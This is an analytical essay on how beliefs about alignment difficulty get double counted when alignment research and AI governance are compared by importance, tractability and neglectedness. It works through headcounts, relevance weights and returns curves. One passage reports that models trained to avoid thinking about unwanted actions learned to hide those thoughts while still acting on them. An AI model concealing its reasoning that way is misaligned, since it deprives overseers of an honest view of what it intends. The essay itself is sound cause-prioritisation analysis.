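# Double counting alignment difficulty when comparing alignment research with AI governance

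## Importance, tractability and neglectedness as a measure of marginal value

Technical alignment research and AI governance both aim to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. People deciding where to work or donate often compare the two by estimating each problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness, then multiplying the three numbers. A belief about how hard alignment will be can affect all three estimates. Double counting occurs when that belief is counted more often than it should be, which makes the product wrong.

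Suppose a graduate student thinks that alignment is very hard. She infers that AI developers will probably fail at it, so the risk is large. She also infers that most of what passes for alignment research won't help when it matters, so almost nobody works on the real problem. She multiplies the large risk by the high neglectedness and concludes that one more alignment researcher is worth far more than one more person in governance. Both inferences are plausible, but she has used the difficulty of alignment twice to raise her estimate without considering how it affects the odds that her own work succeeds.

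Technical alignment research is scientific and engineering work on getting very capable AI systems to reliably do what their developers and users intend. Alignment difficulty is how much relevant work that will take. AI governance is work on the laws, standards, treaties and company policies that shape how people build and use such systems, including the research and advocacy behind them. A catastrophe here means human extinction or something about as bad and as permanent. A full-time equivalent is one person's full working time, so two people working half-time in a field count as one.

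Marginal value is the good that one extra person or dollar does, given what others already put in. It differs from the total good a field does, though the two are easy to confuse. An extra person can add little to a field that is enormously valuable overall.

### The three ratios

Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *ITN framework* (the letters stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness). Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. A careers-advice organisation then took it up, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* presents the factors under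 the names scale, solvability and neglectedness. As ratios they are:

- Importance: the value gained for each per cent of the problem solved.
- Tractability: the per cent of the problem solved for each per cent of extra effort.
- Neglectedness: the per cent by which one extra person raises total effort.

Multiply them and the middle terms cancel:

$$\frac{\text{value}}{\text{per cent solved}} \times \frac{\text{per cent solved}}{\text{per cent more effort}} \times \frac{\text{per cent more effort}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{value}}{\text{extra person}}$$

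What remains is marginal value. Replace the extra person with an extra dollar and the same thing happens.

The terms cancel only if "the problem" means the same thing in the importance and tractability ratios, and "effort" means the same thing in the tractability and neglectedness ratios. The three factors don't need to be independent of one another, because the cancellation is only arithmetic. But if someone measures effort differently for tractability and neglectedness, the product is no longer a measure of value. 80,000 Hours offers the explicit ratios partly to guard against this kind of error. It warns that people who score the factors by feel can double count, because the everyday meanings of the three words overlap.

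Cotton-Barratt's own example was nuclear fusion, with rough 2014 guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research and that having fusion power would be worth $1,000 billion a year. Importance is then $10 billion for each per cent of the problem solved. An extra $1 million raises annual spending by 0.02 per cent, which is the neglectedness term. For tractability, the guess is that each 1 per cent of extra spending solves about 0.11 per cent of the problem. The extra $1 million then solves 0.0022 per cent of the problem, which is worth about $22 million, or $22 for every dollar spent. Cotton-Barratt took this only as a hint that the world underinvests in fusion and as a reason to redo the calculation with better numbers.

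A problem such as fusion power would be solved all at once, so solving 0.0022 per cent of it means raising the probability of a solution by 0.0022 percentage points. A 10 per cent chance of solving the whole problem therefore counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. Alignment estimates nearly always use "per cent of the problem" in this probabilistic sense.

### Logarithmic returns

The 0.11 in the fusion calculation assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort adds the same expected amount of progress. Growing a field from 10 researchers to 20 therefore adds as much as growing it from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes 10 recruits rather than 1,000. Cotton-Barratt guessed that fusion had a 50 per cent chance of success by the time the world had spent 100 times as much on it as it had so far, which is about 6.6 doublings. Spreading the 50 per cent evenly over those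 doublings gives about 7.5 per cent for each, or, for small increases, 0.11 per cent of the problem for each 1 per cent of growth.

Suppose the share of a problem solved is *a* ln *R* plus a constant, where *R* is the effort already going into the problem. One more unit of effort then solves a further *a*/*R* of the problem, which is the product of tractability, *a*, and neglectedness, 1/*R*.

One person joining a field of 10 raises its effort by a tenth, and one joining a field of 1,000 raises it by a thousandth, whatever shape the returns have. The logarithmic assumption adds that tractability stays constant as the field grows, so 1/*R* captures the entire effect of crowding. If two fields are equally important and tractable, one with a hundredth of the people then offers a hundred times the marginal value. An error in the headcount directly affects this estimate, so counting only half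 the people in a field doubles the estimated value of adding one more.

Why should returns look like this? In an essay on research fields, Cotton-Barratt imagines a field that contains many separate problems. Their difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, with about as many problems in each band, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. If researchers clear the easy ones first, each new band costs ten times as much as the one before it and yields roughly the same benefit. (A similar curve comes out for a single problem when nobody knows how hard it is.)

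The empirical support for logarithmic returns is suggestive. Cotton-Barratt (2015) notes in *The law of logarithmic returns* that American drug approvals have continued at a roughly steady rate while the money going into them grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, although other causes may contribute. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported the same pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries in 1978.

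The logarithmic curve fits worst at the very beginning and the very end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones. It is unclear how well a count of contributors tracks progress, but alignment and AI governance are both young fields. If progress grows with the square root of effort, a field with a hundredth of the people offers ten times the marginal value, rather than the hundred times that a logarithmic relation would give.

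### How far tractability can vary

Logarithmic returns also limit how much two problems can differ in tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) opens with a conversation in which one person says that cause A is 300 times larger than cause B, and the other agrees but thinks that B may still deserve the resources, because A might be 100 times less tractable. Kwa argues that a 100-fold difference in tractability is a very strong claim, though people make such claims lightly.

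The baseline is a problem of which one doubling of effort solves an expected 10 per cent. A problem with a tenth of that tractability yields 1 per cent per doubling, so solving an expected 10 per cent takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times today's effort. Kwa thinks that most problems with any solution at all are more tractable than this. With 1,000 times the resources, humanity would surely have more than a 10 per cent chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis. One doubling of effort would solve a problem ten times as tractable as the baseline, and unsolved problems that tractable are rare, at least among those that are also large and neglected. Most problems therefore fall within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction, which gives the hundredfold range.

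*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gives guide figures that cover the same range. A doubling might remove 10 to 100 per cent of the damage where progress is easy and 1 per cent where it is slow. Kwa allows a range of two to three orders of magnitude for the problems that people spend time analysing, which is a little wider than Kwa's title suggests. Fusion, at 7.5 per cent per doubling, is close to the baseline.

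The fusion formula shows why the range is so narrow. Suppose Cotton-Barratt was too optimistic, and an even chance of success requires 10,000 times the spending to date instead of 100 times. The number of doublings rises from 6.6 to 13.3, so tractability halves. A hundredfold error in the estimated effort changes tractability by only a factor of two, which is useful because the effort required is usually what people know least about.

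Kwa lists the conditions under which the result holds. One is that returns are at least roughly logarithmic for the next doubling. Returns on clearing a pile of rubbish from a backyard aren't logarithmic, because each load costs about as much to haul away as the last. The sensible question there is what share of the pile a dollar removes, regardless of how much has already been spent. A reply to Kwa's post gives an opposite case, the COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one when the disease appeared, yet raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have added almost no chance of protecting billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have added a good deal. The reply describes logarithmic returns as essentially a prior for people who don't know the structure of a problem, and says anyone who does should feel free to drop it.

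The problem must also be solvable in principle, and someone must have a plan for solving it. For example, the laws of physics might forbid teleportation, and even if they don't, a physicist who wanted to work on it would have no idea where to begin.

This last condition matters for the student who thinks that alignment is very hard, because she could mean two things with quite different consequences for the value of one more researcher. She might mean that alignment will take many more doublings of effort than people expect, in which case her pessimism should lower tractability only modestly. Or she might mean that nobody has a workable approach, in which case the hundredfold range does not apply and tractability could be close to zero. Some people in the field hold this second view. According to Rob Bensinger's summary, relayed in another reply to Kwa, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,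 an alignment research organisation, saw no promising approach to the core problem.

### What the framework is for

Dickens (2016) argues in *Evaluation Frameworks* that importance, neglectedness and tractability are a proxy for marginal impact. He considers them useful for a first look at a cause, but thinks anyone who knows enough to assess a specific project should do that instead. 80,000 Hours mostly agrees, and calls it sensible to compare interventions directly where past studies exist and share a common outcome, such as years of healthy life per dollar.

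The framework is useful where such data are missing. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of political advocacy, where circumstances keep changing, and original research, where no one knows how long a discovery will take. Alignment research is original research, and much governance work is political advocacy, so comparing the two involves both difficulties. It is hard to see how anyone could compare them today without using something like these three factors, explicitly or not.

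The framework gives coarse answers. On 80,000 Hours' scoring scale, two points represent a factor of ten, and the organisation is reasonably confident that one problem beats another only when they differ by at least four points, a factor of 100. It treats a gap of three points, about thirtyfold, as a close call. That margin may not be enough to absorb double counting, because someone who decides that nine in ten alignment researchers aren't working on the real problem multiplies their estimate of neglectedness by ten before they adjust importance.

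Leaving those researchers out of the count is correct if they contribute nothing and she measures tractability against the same smaller pool of effort. Her view of alignment difficulty affects all three factors: how much risk there is to remove (importance), how much of it another 1 per cent of effort would remove (tractability), and whose effort belongs in the total (neglectedness). The remaining questions are how this one belief changes the product of the factors, and how to tell whether it belongs in each of them or she has counted the same fact twice.

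## Tracing where beliefs about alignment difficulty enter each estimate

Someone who comes to think that alignment is harder should usually raise her estimates of importance and neglectedness and lower her estimate of tractability. The graduate student raised the first two estimates but didn't lower the one for tractability.

### Importance: how much risk remains

Suppose "the problem" is the chance that AI systems with unintended goals cause a catastrophe. Its importance depends on how large that chance is, given the work people already do. Removing 1 per cent of a 40 per cent risk lowers it by 0.4 percentage points, while removing 1 per cent of a 4 per cent risk lowers it by 0.04. If alignment is hard, developers are more likely to build very capable systems before they know how to make them reliable, so the risk is larger and removing 1 per cent of it matters more.

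Informed people's estimates of this risk differ by large factors. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the median respondent in Katja Grace of AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave at least a 5 per cent probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent on average. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions on other subjects, put it at 0.38 per cent. Importance is about eight times higher with the experts' figure than with the superforecasters'.

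Disagreement about alignment difficulty probably explains only part of that gap. Forecasters can also disagree about whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own or how carefully companies will test them. Some of the risk doesn't depend on alignment at all, because people could cause a catastrophe with a system that does exactly what they intend. A forecaster who changes her mind about alignment difficulty should adjust only the part of her risk estimate that depends on it.

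The possible increase in importance is also limited, because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. Someone who starts from a 20 per cent risk can raise her estimate of importance at most fivefold, however hard she comes to think alignment is.

### Tractability: what another per cent of effort achieves

Another 1 per cent of effort solves less of a harder problem, and almost none of it if nobody has a workable approach.

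80,000 Hours' guide *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* considers someone who accepts that the risk of AI systems trying to take power from people is large but expects further research or policy work to accomplish little. It argues that the stakes justify many more people working on the risk even if the chance of success is low, unless reducing the risk is extremely difficult. This is a reasonable way to weigh high importance against low tractability, but the calculation has to include the low chance of success.

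80,000 Hours also mentions people who think it is virtually impossible to reduce the risk without stopping all AI development. On that view the risk is enormous, yet the tractability of technical research is close to zero, so the size of the risk gives almost no reason to do technical research. (It might still give a strong reason to work on governance.)

### Neglectedness: whose work counts

Calculating the neglectedness ratio requires a headcount. A nominal headcount is the number of full-time-equivalent people in a field, regardless of how much each contributes. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* takes its recent figures from Stephen McAleese, who in September 2025 counted about 600 people in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work, which includes governance, policy and advocacy. McAleese's figures for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

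In 2022, one more person raised total effort by 1 per cent in governance and by a third of 1 per cent in technical research. By 2025 the increases were 0.2 per cent and 0.17 per cent, so governance had lost nearly all of its advantage in neglectedness, as measured by headcount. Anyone who still sees a large difference between the two fields must have another reason, and a likely one is a judgement about which of those people do useful work.

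The counts are rough. McAleese searched for organisations that focus on AI safety and estimated each one's staff from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Some of the growth in the counts since 2022 comes from organisations the earlier count missed. Readers also sent corrections. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, compared with McAleese's 10. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed people did work relevant to governing the most transformative kinds of AI.

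In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2023) estimated 400, with a 90 per cent interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. Hilton combined three methods, which gave 196, 267 and 580 technical researchers for roughly the same period. The highest figure came from adapting an estimate by Gavin Leech that counts part of the work of academics outside the field. Hilton also guessed that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as running the organisations that employ the researchers. Including them would triple the total.

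Figures from 2026 are even less precise. 80,000 Hours thinks the 2025 total of 1,100 is probably an undercount, because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can compete with humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Not all of them work on power-seeking AI, so this estimate isn't a count of people working on alignment.

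Trainees further complicate the count of researchers. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026. If each fellowship lasted three months, the fellows would add up to about 500 full-time equivalents, nearly as many as McAleese estimates for the whole technical field.

Definitions matter just as much when counting safety staff at AI companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reports roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It notes that the count doesn't define "safety", and that alignment research, policy and protecting users from abuse are different jobs. McAleese's list of technical staff has only 85 people across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and none at xAI.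 For OpenAI alone, McAleese lists 15 technical people, while Mentat reports about 200 safety staff.

People can disagree severalfold about the nominal headcount even if they agree on how hard alignment is. Beliefs about difficulty add a further adjustment through the relevance weight, which is the share of a person's work, from 0 to 1, that is relevant to preventing catastrophe under a given view of difficulty. Multiplying the nominal headcount by the average weight gives the effective headcount.

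Much current alignment work tries to improve methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If that approach keeps working as models improve, someone refining it is working on the real problem. 80,000 Hours warns that it might fail once models are too advanced for people to evaluate their output. Someone who expects this may give the same researcher a weight close to zero.

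The table applies three invented weights to the 600 technical researchers. The last column shows how much one new person raises total effort, assuming all of that person's work counts. Someone with a low opinion of the field needs to defend that assumption.

| View of alignment | Relevance weight | Effective headcount | Increase in effort from one new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 600 | 0.17 per cent |
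| Middle | 0.4 | 240 | 0.42 per cent |
| Hard | 0.05 | 30 | 3.3 per cent |

Moving from the easy view to the hard one makes the field look 20 times as neglected, whereas importance can rise at most fivefold for someone who starts from a 20 per cent risk. The effect on neglectedness is also easier to overlook, because "only about 30 people work on this" sounds like a checkable fact, even though it comes from multiplying a count of 600 by 0.05, which is an opinion about alignment.

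Some people would choose a weight even lower than 0.05. Someone might think, for example, that only theoretical work will help, such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of how a system could reason and pursue goals reliably. In McAleese's 2025 list, the active organisations in the agent foundations and theoretical categories have 12 people between them, or 2 per cent of the technical total.

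### Researchers outside the field

Relevance weights can also increase the headcount, since many people who don't call themselves alignment researchers may be doing work that helps. Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI, so even a tiny relevant share of their work could rival everything the dedicated field does.

Some research that makes AI systems more capable also makes current systems safer. Robustness is an example, because a system that breaks when its input is slightly noisy is both less useful and less safe. Some of the work on current systems may then carry over to the far more capable systems that could cause a catastrophe. The relevant share of academic work is

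$$(c \times o + s) \times t$$

where *c* is the share of academic AI work that aims at greater capability, *o* is the part of it that also helps with the safety of current systems, *s* is the share that aims at such safety directly, and *t* is the part of all this safety work that carries over to much more capable systems.

Suppose, for illustration, that the relevant share is 2 per cent of 90,000 academics, or 1,800 people. Leech discounted academic work by 80 per cent because it isn't aimed at the problem. The same discount here would leave the equivalent of 360 dedicated researchers, which would increase a field of 600 by 60 per cent.

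Beliefs about difficulty affect this estimate through *t*. If alignment is fairly easy, lessons from today's systems should carry over well, and academia makes the field noticeably less neglected. If making far more capable systems safe is a different kind of problem, *t* may be close to zero, in which case the number of academics no longer matters. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard can therefore dismiss most of the dedicated field and nearly all of academia for the same reason.

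One critic of Leech's estimate did roughly this. The critic thought that the core problems of alignment need focused attention and that people working on something else probably won't solve them. The critic guessed that the dedicated field does about 70 per cent of the work, weighted by value. Outsiders would then add about 43 per cent to the dedicated field's work, which is less than academia alone adds in the illustration, but not negligible.

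Another reply pointed out that nearly every cause gets help from outsiders. Biomedical researchers with no special interest in ageing still produce much of the knowledge that might slow it. Outside help makes alignment look less neglected than another problem only if alignment gets proportionally more of it. AI governance also gets outside help. Civil servants and lawyers working on product safety or export controls may be building institutions that later help with advanced AI. Counting academics toward technical work but leaving these people out of the governance count would bias the comparison.

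### One observation under several criteria

In 2016 one user of the framework described how people who score causes by feel can double count neglectedness. A neglected cause scores well on neglectedness, but also on importance, because the problem is still serious when so few people have worked on it, and on tractability, because nobody has yet taken the most promising approaches. Most of the case for the cause then rests on the fact that few people work on it, although neglectedness is supposed to be only a third of the score.

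The proposed remedy was to rate each factor while holding the others fixed. To rate importance, a person asks how important the problem would be if nobody were doing anything about it, or how important it is compared with equally neglected problems. To rate tractability, they ask how tractable the problem would be if nobody were working on it. They must use the same method for every cause in the comparison.

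A commenter found it strange to take a best estimate of a cause's effectiveness, split it into three parts, and then recombine them, since each step loses information and the result is another estimate of the same thing. The commenter thought the framework was more useful to someone who knows how important a problem is overall but not what an additional contribution would achieve, which that person can then estimate using tractability and neglectedness.

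The objection holds for anyone who already has a direct estimate of marginal value, since splitting it up can only add errors. But few people comparing alignment with governance have one. They usually have an opinion about the risk and some idea of how many people work in each field, and are trying to work out what one more person would achieve.

For them, the remedy deals with a real confusion about which risk they are measuring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk would be 40 per cent if nobody worked on alignment and is 30 per cent with the present field. One more researcher lowers it by 0.003 percentage points. That is 0.01 per cent of the risk that remains, or 0.0075 per cent of the risk there would be without any work. Either starting point gives the right product:

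$$0.01\% \times 30 = 0.0075\% \times 40 = 0.003 \text{ percentage points}$$

Someone who rates importance as if nobody were working on the problem, but rates tractability against the risk that remains, will multiply 0.01 per cent by 40 and get 0.004. That is a third too high, even though each number is correct for the baseline it uses.

Holding the other factors fixed doesn't solve the student's problem, because alignment difficulty influences all three factors without being one of them. Even if she imagines that nobody works on alignment, her estimate of the risk will still depend on how hard she thinks alignment is. She needs to hold her view of difficulty fixed, so that her estimates of the risk, the effect of more effort and the headcount all apply to the same situation.

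### One belief with three effects

A belief about difficulty can legitimately change all three factors. Suppose the student expects methods based on human feedback to fail once people can't judge what a model produces. The risk at present effort is larger, because companies rely on those methods. Another 1 per cent of effort probably achieves less, because the possible replacements are unproven. Someone who spends all day improving human feedback may contribute little to the effective headcount. These are three different consequences, and leaving one out would make the estimate worse.

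The error is to let one piece of evidence change the belief more than once. Suppose the student begins with even odds that alignment is hard. She then reads on 80,000 Hours that when OpenAI researchers tried to train models not to think about unwanted actions, the models could learn to hide those thoughts without being deterred from the actions. She judges this result to be twice as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. Her odds should move to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent, and she should use that figure for all three factors.

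Instead, she uses 67 per cent when she estimates the risk. When she estimates the headcount, she takes the same result as a reason to doubt that current research is useful, so she doubles the odds again and uses 80 per cent. If she does this once more for tractability, she reaches 89 per cent. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but each of her three factors now assumes a different probability. Repeating the update in the headcount makes another alignment researcher look more valuable, while repeating it in tractability makes one look less valuable, so the errors may partly cancel. Alignment research enthusiasts are more likely to make the first mistake than the second.

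Readers can make the same error with survey results. 80,000 Hours reports that most respondents to Grace's survey also said alignment was harder than other problems in AI. A reader might start from the respondents' median estimate of the risk, then raise it because most respondents consider alignment hard. But the respondents presumably took that difficulty into account in their estimates, so the reader would be counting it twice.

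These questions help to find each place where a belief about difficulty has entered an estimate:

- Does "the problem" mean the risk that remains after present work, or the risk there would be if nobody worked on it? Do importance and tractability both use that meaning?
- How much of the estimated risk would disappear if alignment turned out to be easy?
- Does "hard" mean that alignment needs several more doublings of effort, or that nobody has a workable approach? Which of these does the tractability figure assume?
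- Who is in the nominal headcount? Does it include trainees, support staff, academics and company employees whose jobs are only partly about safety?
- Which of those people would count for less if alignment were harder, and does the tractability figure describe the effect of growing the group that remains?
- Is the new person's own work as relevant as the estimate assumes, given what it assumes about everyone else's?
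- What probability of alignment being hard lies behind each of the three factors, and is it the same probability?
- Has any study, survey or expert opinion changed one of the factors directly after it had already changed the belief about difficulty?
- Would the governance estimate change if the same person answered these questions about it?

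## Adjusting the headcount for quality without counting difficulty twice

The graduate student gives current alignment research a relevance weight of 0.05, which makes the field look 20 times as neglected as it does on the easy view. She gets this twentyfold gain by applying the weight to everyone's work except her own. If her work turns out to be only as relevant as everyone else's, she adds 0.05 of a relevant researcher to an effective headcount of 30. That raises total effort by 0.17 per cent, the same as on the easy view.

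### Why the weight cancels

Let *R* be the nominal headcount and *w* the average relevance weight, so that the effective headcount is *wR*. Under logarithmic returns, the share of the problem solved is *a* ln(*wR*) plus a constant. A newcomer whose own relevance weight is *v* adds *v* to the effective headcount, which solves a further *av*/(*wR*) of the problem. Multiplying by importance, and writing *k* for importance times tractability, gives

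$$\text{value of one extra person} = \frac{k\,v}{w\,R}$$

An average newcomer has the field's average relevance weight, so *v* = *w*. The weights cancel, leaving *k*/*R*, the value she would have calculated from the nominal headcount. A directed newcomer works only on what matters under the view in question, so *v* = 1 and the value is *k*/(*wR*). This is 1/*w* times the value of an average newcomer, or 20 times when *w* = 0.05.

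Most real newcomers probably fall somewhere between the two, and a few fall below the average. For a field of 600 with an average weight of 0.05:

| Newcomer's relevance weight | Increase in effective effort | Value compared with an average newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.07 per cent | 0.4 times |
| 0.05 (average) | 0.17 per cent | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 per cent | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 per cent | 10 times |
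| 1 (directed) | 3.3 per cent | 20 times |

The common error is to discount the existing staff but count the newcomer in full, without showing that newcomers can do more relevant work. A low opinion of the field is not evidence that the student is a directed newcomer, though they may well be one. If anything, it suggests that relevant work is difficult to do.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used the same formula to compare safety work for a world where human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for a world where it arrives later. In this formula, the chance that one more unit of work solves the problem is proportional to that unit's relevance divided by the total relevance-weighted resources the problem will receive before anyone needs the solution. The unit's relevance and the total are separate quantities, and Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to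 estimate each separately.

That total also includes future work, which today's headcount leaves out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field has done 600 person-years of work at a weight of 0.05 and will do another 6,000 at a weight of 0.5, because people will understand the problem better as advanced AI gets closer. The average weight over the whole effort is then about 0.46, so a directed newcomer today is worth only about 2.2 times as much as an average contributor, and someone whose weight is 0.05 about a ninth as much. The student can claim the full factor of 20 only if she expects the field to stay as irrelevant as she thinks it is now.

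80,000 Hours makes much the same point about cancellation without the algebra. It usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people deliberately trying to solve the problem, and allows for everyone else's contribution in the tractability score. It adds that a weighted measure of effort should give roughly the same answer if the neglectedness and tractability estimates both use it.

For example, if a field has 600 dedicated researchers and outside academics do the work of another 360, one recruit raises the total of 960 by 0.104 per cent. The recruit raises the dedicated group alone by 0.167 per cent, but a given percentage increase in that group is only 62.5 per cent as effective as the same increase in the total, which again gives 0.104 per cent. Including the academics in the headcount and also lowering tractability because of them gives 0.065 per cent, which counts them twice and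 makes alignment look worse than it should.

### One fact in two forms

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* uses a simple model in which people solve a problem completely once they have put in a threshold amount of work, *D*. The outcome depends on the ratio of required work to effective work, *D*/(*wR*), so making *D* twenty times larger has the same effect as making *w* twenty times smaller.

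Suppose alignment needs 6,000 person-years of relevant work. If all the work of 600 researchers is relevant, they finish in ten years. A pessimist might say that alignment needs twenty times as much of today's kind of work, or 120,000 person-years, which would take 200 years. Or she might say that it still needs 6,000 person-years but only a twentieth of today's work is relevant. The field then supplies 30 relevant person-years a year and again takes 200 years. These can be two ways of stating the same belief. If she applies both as separate facts, her estimate becomes 4,000 years.

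The first wording makes the error in the headcount easier to see. Someone who hears that alignment needs twenty times more of today's work is not tempted to conclude that one more researcher doing that work is worth twenty times as much. The second wording makes that conclusion seem natural, although it describes the same situation. A directed newcomer has the same advantage under either wording, because she does as much as 20 present researchers, and 20 out of 600 is the same proportion as 1 out of 30.

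Both claims can still be true if they rest on different facts. The student can ask herself how long alignment would take if all 600 researchers switched tomorrow to the work she considers relevant. If her answer is ten years, her pessimism is entirely about relevance. If it is 30 years, she also thinks the problem needs three times as much relevant work as the illustration assumes, and that factor of three belongs in *D*.

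The ratio also affects tractability, which is part of *k* in the formula. In the fusion calculation, an even chance of success required 100 times the effort to date, or 6.6 doublings at about 7.5 per cent each. If the same figures described alignment and only a twentieth of the effort so far were relevant, an even chance would require 2,000 times the effective effort to date, or 11 doublings at about 4.6 per cent each. Tractability falls by about 40 per cent, so a directed newcomer is worth about 12 times as much as one more person in a fully relevant field, and an average newcomer about 0.6 times as much. Shrinking the headcount while keeping the old tractability figure leaves out this reduction. Importance may also rise, but that is a separate estimate.

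### Returns that are not logarithmic

The exact cancellation depends on logarithmic returns. More generally, suppose that the value of one more unit of relevant work is proportional to effective effort raised to the power −*e*. A newcomer then adds value in proportion to *v*(*wR*)^−*e*. Compared with one more person in a fully relevant field of the same size, an average newcomer is worth

$$w \times w^{-e} = w^{1-e}$$

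and a directed newcomer is worth *w*^−*e*. At a weight of 0.05, the results are:

| *e* | How returns behave | Average newcomer | Directed newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant: crowding has no effect | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Progress grows with the square root of effort | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 1 | Logarithmic | 1 | 20 |
| 1.5 | Returns fall faster than logarithmic | 4.5 | 89 |

An average newcomer raises effective effort by a fraction 1/*R* in every row, because the same weight applies to her and to everyone else. Tractability differs between rows unless returns are logarithmic. In a field with little effective effort, it is lower when *e* is below 1 and higher when *e* is above 1.

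The exponent depends on how much the opportunities in a field vary in quality. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* argues that if the cost-effectiveness of opportunities follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few are far better than most, marginal returns follow a power of this kind. At *e* = 1, doubling the standard that an opportunity must meet halves the amount of work available. At *e* = 0.5, the same doubling leaves only a quarter of the work, so outstanding opportunities are scarce and little is lost by using them up. At *e* = 1.5, it leaves about 63 per cent, and the best opportunities are so much better than the rest that being early matters a great deal.

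If *e* = 0.5, the student's low opinion of the field should make her less keen to join it as an average newcomer, because she would waste 95 per cent of her effort and the lack of competition would make up for only part of that loss. If *e* = 1.5, the lack of competition more than makes up for the loss, so even an average newcomer gains from the field's irrelevance.

An exponent below 1 seems more plausible for alignment. Wagner-Döbler's square-root relation for young fields corresponds to an exponent of 0.5, and Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be better than logarithmic early in a field and worse late in it. Open Philanthropy used an exponent of 0.375 to model the returns of GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. With that exponent, an average newcomer would be worth 0.15 and a directed one about 3, though spending on health charities is weak evidence about alignment research.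 80,000 Hours also says that returns might increase at very small scales. If 30 relevant researchers are too few to review one another's work or train successors, an average newcomer could be worth less than the 0.05 in the table's first row.

### Matching the problem to the people in the count

A correct relevance weight doesn't help if importance and neglectedness describe different problems. One critic of these estimates calls this fault mismatched boundaries, meaning that people consider a broad problem when they estimate importance but count a narrow set of workers when they estimate neglectedness. The critic's example is improving institutional decision-making. It looks important because saner governments would be enormously valuable, and it looks neglected because few people describe their job that way, although many others already help institutions decide better.

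The student makes this mistake if she measures importance by the whole risk from misaligned AI but counts only the dozen people who do theoretical work. Suppose the risk is 20 percentage points, and completely successful theoretical work would remove only 5 of them because developers might ignore the results or fail for other reasons. She would then have overstated the importance of theoretical work fourfold.

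The critic prefers to define the problem to match the work counted in the headcount. If she counts only theorists, importance should cover only the 5 points that theory could remove. She could also keep the 20 points and count everyone whose work helps to reduce them, or keep the 20 points and the dozen theorists and divide tractability by four. Any one of these corrections is enough, and making two would understate the value of theory.

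The rule that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability can make the mismatch worse. Suppose someone redefines a project to vaccinate 100 people so that it includes another 100,000 in a war zone whom nobody can reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold, and neglectedness barely changes because hardly anyone is trying to reach the new group. If the analyst assumes that tractability has fallen by at most a factor of 100, the project looks at least ten times better, even though the extra money would still go to the original 100 people. An alignment estimate can grow in the same way if its definition of success expands from reliable AI systems to a good long-run future while the research stays the same.

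Defining a problem more narrowly can also make it look more pressing. 80,000 Hours notes that malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole because malaria is an especially promising part of it. The finding is sound, but it misleads when someone compares a carefully chosen part of one field with the whole of another. The student would make this mistake if she compared the most promising part of alignment with all of AI governance, even if every part of her alignment estimate used the same boundaries.

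### Overlap and correlation

Health economists have long faced a version of this problem. In multi-criteria decision analysis, people score treatments on several criteria, weight each criterion by how much they care about it, and usually add up the weighted scores. In *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis for Health Care Decision Making*, Marsh, IJzerman and colleagues (2016) set out good practice for a task force of ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research. They require, among other things, that criteria don't overlap. For instance, trials of treatments for psoriatic arthritis often report how many patients improve by at least 20 per cent and how many by at least 50 per cent. A patient who improves by 50 per cent meets both standards, so an analysis that uses both as criteria counts the same improvement twice.

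The guidance also distinguishes overlap from correlation. Two criteria can rise and fall together while measuring different things, and then both belong in the analysis. Importance and neglectedness are correlated because both depend on alignment difficulty, but that is no reason to remove either. They overlap when the student rates importance higher because so few people do relevant work, even though her risk estimate already assumes the current level of that work.

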